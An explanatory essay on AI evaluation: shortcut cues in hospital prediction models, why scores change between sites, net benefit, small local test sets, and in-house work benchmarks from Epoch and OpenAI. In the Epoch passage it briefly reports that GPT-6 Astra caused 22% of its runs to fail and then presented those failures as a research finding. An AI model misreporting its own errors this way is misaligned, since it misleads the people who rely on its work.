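The models were deliberately simple, so the 68% doesn't mean timing would matter more than results in a model with the full record. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on these signals might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. Another hospital might draw blood from every patient at 4 am so the results are ready for the morning round. A 4 am test there would reveal little about how worried the doctors were.

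Filling in missing results doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of testing from a model. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before making predictions. Its developers acknowledge that the pattern remains partly available to the model, and they measure the pattern's contribution separately.

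### Four tests for shortcuts

A builder can first try to predict the label from metadata alone, such as the ward code, the hour of admission, the type of scanner and the number of tests ordered. At the example hospital, the ward code alone gives an AUROC of 0.79, and a model with every note and blood result should do clearly better. The builder can also score each ward separately. The program that reads only the ward code would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each ward, because it gives everyone there the same risk. However, this check works only if someone thinks of the ward as a possible cue, and it can't show whether the cue would work at another hospital.

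Predicting the site from the inputs, as in the X-ray and slide experiments, shows whether a cue is present, but not whether a model uses it to predict the label. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, recognising the hospital no longer helped, and the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the original hospitals. The builder should therefore also report how often each label occurs at each site.

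Holding out whole sites tests whether the model depends on local cues. With records from five hospitals, the builder can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. If there are many small sites, the builder can group them so that each group has a similar share of positive cases. Howard and colleagues wrote an optimisation program to do this.

This test won't catch a shortcut that exists at every site. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A model that learns to detect tubes could score well at any hospital but miss the condition in an untreated emergency patient, for whom the diagnosis is most useful.

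The builder can also mask the suspected cue and score the model again. At the example hospital, the builder could replace each ward code in the test data with a random one. A large drop in the score would show that the model relied on the code. The next step is to retrain the model without the code and see whether it finds a substitute, such as the ward's note template.

Masking often removes less site information than the builder expects. Laboratories commonly adjust slide colours to a shared standard, but after Howard and colleagues did this, networks still identified the source hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85. In a separate experiment, the team added an artificial staining effect to 23 slides from one hospital. A network identified these slides perfectly, and its AUROC was still 0.934 after the slides were converted to greyscale.

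### Doctors use such cues too

Lasko, Strobl and Stead object to calling shortcuts cheating. A radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and a pathologist wants to know which part of the body a sample came from. If a model can infer such things from its inputs, they see no reason it shouldn't use them. They also warn that removing every pattern that varies between sites could ruin a model's performance, because local habits affect almost everything in a medical record.

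This is a good argument for a tool that only one hospital will use, because if patients in 7B really are more likely to die, ignoring the ward makes the predictions worse. It is weaker for a benchmark whose score will guide other hospitals. A doctor who moves to a hospital where 7B is the maternity ward will soon stop treating the ward as a sign of danger, but a model will keep predicting higher risk there until someone retrains it. Hidden cues can also mislead the doctor who uses the model. A radiologist who already knows that a patient is in intensive care may take a high risk score as independent evidence, when the score only reflects the use of the intensive care scanner.

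The work on tissue slides suggests that removing site patterns doesn't always reduce performance. The ten models that Filiot and colleagues retrained became more robust and also performed better overall on three sets of other tasks. The effect of removing a pattern may depend on the type of cue. A laboratory's choice of stain has nothing to do with a patient's tumour, whereas a doctor's decision to order a test at 4 am reflects a judgement about the patient.

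For medical records, Lasko, Strobl and Stead propose keeping the local information but dividing the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each site, would use the site's records to estimate the hidden causes and effects. A disease model, shared by all sites, would make predictions from those estimates. They cite an eye-scan system with a similar design, whose error rate for specialist referrals rose from 5.5% to 46% on a new type of scanner. Retraining only the part that maps the tissue layers cut the error rate to 3%. But most of the hidden causes behind a hospital record are much harder to label than tissue layers, which experts could label by eye.

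A benchmark builder can avoid settling this dispute by publishing two scores. The example hospital could publish one score with all the information available at hour 24 and another without ward codes, test times and templated text. The first would be more useful for choosing a tool for its own wards, and other hospitals could take a large gap between the two as a warning that the model may depend on local habits.

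## What one institution's benchmark says about another

If a model had an AUROC of 0.86 on the example hospital's test, managers at a second hospital might conclude that it would score about 0.86 on their own patients, that it would beat a rival that scored 0.82, or that it would help their staff. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

In the invented results below, both hospitals ran the same three models on their own records.

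| Model | AUROC, example hospital | AUROC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Every model scores at least 0.11 lower at the second hospital, so the first hospital's scores overstate how well the models do there. The ranking is the same at both, so the second hospital could have picked model A from the first hospital's results alone. This pattern is likely when the second hospital's test is harder for every model, for example because more of its labels are wrong at random.

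A ranking is less likely to hold at another institution when the models rely on different kinds of information. The program that reads only the ward code scored 0.79 at the example hospital, which would put it ahead of model C. At the hospital where 7B is the maternity ward, it scored 0.46 and would come last.

Whether any of these models would help depends on facts that neither column contains, such as what the staff already know and what they would do with a warning.

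### Why scores change between hospitals

Medical AI models have had trouble with data from other sites since the field began. In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere, as Lasko, Strobl and Stead recount in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. Bruce and Yarnall had the same trouble with data from three sites. A decade later, Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed because the accuracy, frequency and even the definitions of clinical observations differed from place to place.

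Adding a new site's data to the training set usually improves a model's performance at that site. But according to Lasko, Strobl and Stead, its performance at a third site can then be almost random. Success at one new site is therefore weak evidence that the model will succeed at the next.

A model's score can also fall at a new site because the outcome is defined differently there. Epic's sepsis model performed worse when Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021, and Lasko, Strobl and Stead attribute at least part of the drop to the outside test's more careful definition of sepsis.

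Suppose a developer counts only the sepsis cases that doctors treated, and its model flags 40 of 50, or 80%. At a second hospital, the model again flags 40 of 50 treated cases. But the evaluators there also count 50 patients who met the clinical criteria for sepsis but weren't treated, and the model flags only 15 of them. Its overall detection rate is now 55%, although its rate on treated cases is still 80%.

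The 55% is the better figure for judging a tool meant to find sepsis that doctors miss, but it doesn't show that the model works worse at the second hospital. To show that, the evaluators would have to apply both definitions at both hospitals. Such choices can matter a lot even at one site. The University of Michigan's results for Epic's model, for example, depended heavily on which scores the researchers counted.

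The inputs can differ in the same way. Lasko, Strobl and Stead note that two hospitals may both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still give equivalent tests different codes. A model that looks for one code will then find no result. They also mention results in different or mislabelled units. An engineer can fix these problems by matching the codes and converting the units, so it makes sense to rule them out before concluding that the model works poorly for the new hospital's patients.

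Models sometimes score higher at a new site, and an easier mix of cases can be the reason. A model that is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones will score 82.5% at a hospital where half the cases are easy and 90% at one where four-fifths are easy. Lasko, Strobl and Stead warn that someone could exploit this by filling a test set with easy cases. Reports of outside results, good or bad, should therefore describe the patients.

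### Twelve hospitals behind one score

The multi-hospital part of LeakBench shows how much a combined score can hide. Bao and colleagues started with 1.94 million admissions to 14 Chinese hospitals. They excluded two hospitals whose recorded death rates were implausibly low, leaving 1,793,961 admissions, 0.52% of which ended in death. Including all 14 hospitals did not change their conclusions.

The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.925 across all admissions and 0.866 at the hospital where it performed worst. Scores differed by up to 0.11 between hospitals. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the survivor as being at higher risk 13.4% of the time at that worst-scoring hospital, compared with 7.5% overall. The data included about 9,300 deaths, an average of almost 780 per hospital, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the worst-scoring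 hospital was unusually small.

The combined score of 0.925 compares patients who died with survivors across hospitals as well as within them, so it isn't an average of the hospitals' scores. A model can raise it by recognising which hospitals have more deaths, as the pneumonia model did with X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Bao and colleagues therefore require a separate score for each hospital and compare the combined score with an average that weights every hospital equally.

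If a thirteenth hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the other 12, there is a one in 13 chance (about 8%) that it will do worse than all of them. More patients from the same 12 hospitals wouldn't change this. The number of hospitals also limits how precisely the average can be estimated. On their artificial data, Bao and colleagues estimated the average hospital's AUROC at 0.765, with a 95% interval from 0.718 to 0.820 when they allowed for differences between hospitals.

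Each hospital was also held out in turn. Between 63% and 86% of a held-out hospital's admissions contained only diagnosis codes that the model had seen in training. For the rest, which contained at least one unseen code, AUROC was still between 0.84 and 0.96 at every hospital.

An unfamiliar code can still be a sign of trouble. In a separate study of readmissions that Bao and colleagues cite, a model had an AUROC of 0.889 at one hospital but only 0.478 for the 4,617 admissions there with one code. Only 96 of those patients were readmitted, so the second figure could be off by about 0.06 either way, but even then the model did little or no better than chance. A hospital could meet the average and still have a large group of patients for whom the model is useless.

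These results concern models' scores and don't show whether a ranking of models at one hospital would hold at another. Testing that would require running several models on the same task at many hospitals. Collections such as BRIDGE don't settle the question because their datasets differ in both task and origin, and either could cause a change in ranking.

### When a good score doesn't help anyone

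AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but staff have to decide whom to see. Net benefit is a measure that takes this decision into account. If n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which staff would act, then

net benefit = (deaths flagged ÷ n) − (survivors flagged ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose a model flags 200 of the example hospital's 2,000 test admissions, and 40 of the flagged patients die. A senior doctor reviews everyone the model flags. If the hospital accepts up to 19 unnecessary reviews for each dying patient it reaches, p is 5%. The net benefit is 40/2,000 − (160/2,000) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.016. The model is better than reviewing nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or reviewing everyone, which has a net benefit of −0.021.

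But suppose a senior doctor was already seeing 35 of the 40 patients who died and 60 of the 160 survivors. The model then adds reviews for the other five patients who died, along with 100 unnecessary reviews. That is 20 unnecessary reviews for each additional dying patient reviewed, slightly more than the hospital was willing to accept. The model's AUROC is the same in both cases.

Bao and colleagues also check net benefit at thresholds from 2% to 10%. One of their artificial test cases had an AUROC of 0.76, but its threshold for raising alarms was so aggressive that, at the low end of that range, it was no better than treating everyone, and at 10% it did net harm.

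On the 12 hospitals' data, Bao and colleagues' model without leakage had a net benefit of 0.0013 at the 5% threshold. This is equivalent to finding 1.3 dying patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms, at hospitals where about five per 1,000 die. An AUROC of 0.925 sounds much more impressive. They write that even this result doesn't establish clinical usefulness, because it comes from old records. To find out what doctors do with the warnings, a hospital has to try the model in practice.

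### Benchmarks made from an organisation's own work

Some organisations test AI on the work they would like it to do. They should learn more about its usefulness this way than from a general exam, though the results may be less useful to anyone else.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

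Epoch graded the results with the criteria it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of them on average, though the criteria differ in difficulty. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A mistake like that can ruin an experiment even if the work meets most of the other criteria.

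*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round, which Epoch published in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Yet *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the two leaders are nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it.

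An overall score can hide strengths and weaknesses, which may partly explain the difference. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Two models with the same total can therefore differ widely on the mix of work that one organisation does.

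Another work benchmark puts the two newer models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks that they made with 14 specialised data suppliers. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They also call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. Both benchmarks could be right, and a law firm and a research group could reasonably choose different models.

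The 17-point gap could also be partly due to chance. If the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would be uncertain by about 17 points either way, as much as the gap itself.

Epoch's standard is also specific to Epoch. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. Most organisations would probably prefer the simple chart, but some would care less about the difference than Epoch does. The level of the standard also matters. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of its employees. An organisation that would otherwise hire a contractor could draw a different conclusion from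 the same work.

Changes to the set of tasks also affect the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% raises its average to 68%. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it makes the average a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

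The removed task is still the best evidence that Epoch's test predicts usefulness at Epoch. The model met the standard on that task, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Many other work benchmarks have no such connection to an employer's decision. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one of these, APEX-Agents. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote its tasks from scratch, and reviewers then used language models to make some of them harder. It is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

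### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's data come from real requests from its researchers, so they are closer to institutional records than Epoch's prepared tasks. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how its coding agents contribute to AI research. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports these figures.

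The 54-point difference occurred within one company. A firm that mainly writes serving code would learn little from the 79%, and even a correct overall average would mislead it.

In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increases may not reflect improved ability alone.

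This effect can be large. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of both, it succeeds on 40%. If they learn what it is good at and make 90% of their requests routine, it succeeds on 56%, although the agent hasn't changed. Researchers who come to trust an agent may instead give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. OpenAI's data can't show how the agents would do on tasks that nobody gave them, just as court records can't show whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial.

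OpenAI also decides what counts as success. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explained that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and that the published rates excluded uncertain cases. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate any error in the newer figures.

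Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks completed with human help. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention, so excluding them could halve that group's rate.

OpenAI has a stronger interest in the result than Epoch does, because it sells the agents it is grading. That isn't evidence that its figures are wrong, and the low score for serving code doesn't help it sell them. But outsiders can't check the figures without seeing the requests. It would help if OpenAI let an outside engineer grade a random sample of tasks, including some with uncertain classifications, and published how often the engineer's grades matched its own.

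### How much 200 local items can tell

A hospital that wants its own evidence may have only a small test. Suppose its clinicians check 200 items, and a model answers 80% correctly. The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. That interval is narrow enough to reject the model if the hospital expected it to be right 95% of the time.

Choosing between two good models is harder. Suppose model A gets 80% and model B gets 75% on the same 200 items. A alone is right on 25 items and B alone on 15. The 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from about −1 to 11 points, so B could still be the better model. If the same pattern continued, the hospital would need roughly 600 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

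For rare outcomes, the number of patients is a poor guide to the score's precision. At the example hospital's death rate of 3%, 200 random admissions would include about six deaths. By a common approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would then have a 95% interval from 0.58 to almost 1, so the model could be nearly useless or nearly perfect.

| Items tested | Deaths | Survivors | 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 |
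|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random admissions | 6 | 194 | 0.58 to about 1 |
| 200 chosen admissions | 60 | 140 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| All 2,000 test admissions | 60 | 1,940 | 0.73 to 0.87 |

The sample in the middle row includes every death in the test set and a random selection of survivors. It gives almost as precise an estimate as all 2,000 admissions and requires a tenth of the checking. AUROC needs no adjustment, but the hospital would have to adjust AUPRC and the share of false alarms to reflect the true death rate before reporting them.

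### Local tests or outside data?

Researchers disagree about whether to validate models on local or outside data. Futoma and colleagues in 2020 and Youssef and colleagues in 2023 argued for repeated local validation. Others argue that only outside data can reveal shortcuts, and that small sites can't validate a model alone.

The case for local tests is that a hospital needs to know how a model will do on its own patients, and success elsewhere doesn't guarantee success there. The evidence supports the second point. Scores at the 12 Chinese hospitals differed by up to 0.11, and in the MedPerf trial of brain tumour models, one model did far worse at one institution than at another. The case for repeating the tests is that patients, staff and equipment change.

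If these premises are right, no outside result can replace a local test. Outside results can still be useful, because a failure elsewhere can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in local data. For instance, the ward-code program would do well in every local test until the managers moved the frail patients, but a single test at another hospital could expose the problem years earlier.

A program that passes a local test may remain useful until the ward changes, but the hospital can't detect the failure by retesting until it has recorded enough new deaths. The example hospital has about 2,000 admissions and 60 deaths a year. A monthly test would include only about five deaths, far too few for a precise result, and collecting 60 new deaths would take a year. The hospital could react faster by monitoring the inputs, for instance by checking each month whether a ward's patients have suddenly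 become younger, but it would have to know which inputs matter.

The objection about small sites is also correct. A hospital with a tenth as many admissions would need ten years to see 60 deaths, and by then the model would be long out of date. Even with more patients, a local test would still give higher scores to models that repeat the hospital's own recording mistakes.

Tests on other hospitals' records won't detect a model's reliance on a shortcut that exists at every hospital. When a model fails one of these tests, the result also doesn't show which local habit caused the failure. A hospital deciding whether to use a model should therefore give more weight to a sufficiently large, well-labelled test on its own records than to any number of good results from elsewhere. A benchmark published for many hospitals to use, however, needs to cover several sites and report a score for each.

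A small hospital can combine its own benchmark results with scores from other hospitals. Suppose a model's accuracy at other hospitals averages 85%, with a standard deviation of four points between hospitals. On 200 local items it gets 78%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives an estimate of about 80%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Including the outside scores makes the estimate a little more precise and moves it towards the average at other hospitals.

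This calculation assumes that the local hospital broadly resembles the others. A children's hospital, for example, should give little weight to scores from adult wards. Results from other hospitals also count for less as the amount of local data grows. If the model had scored 78% on 2,000 local items instead of 200, the combined estimate would be 78.4%.
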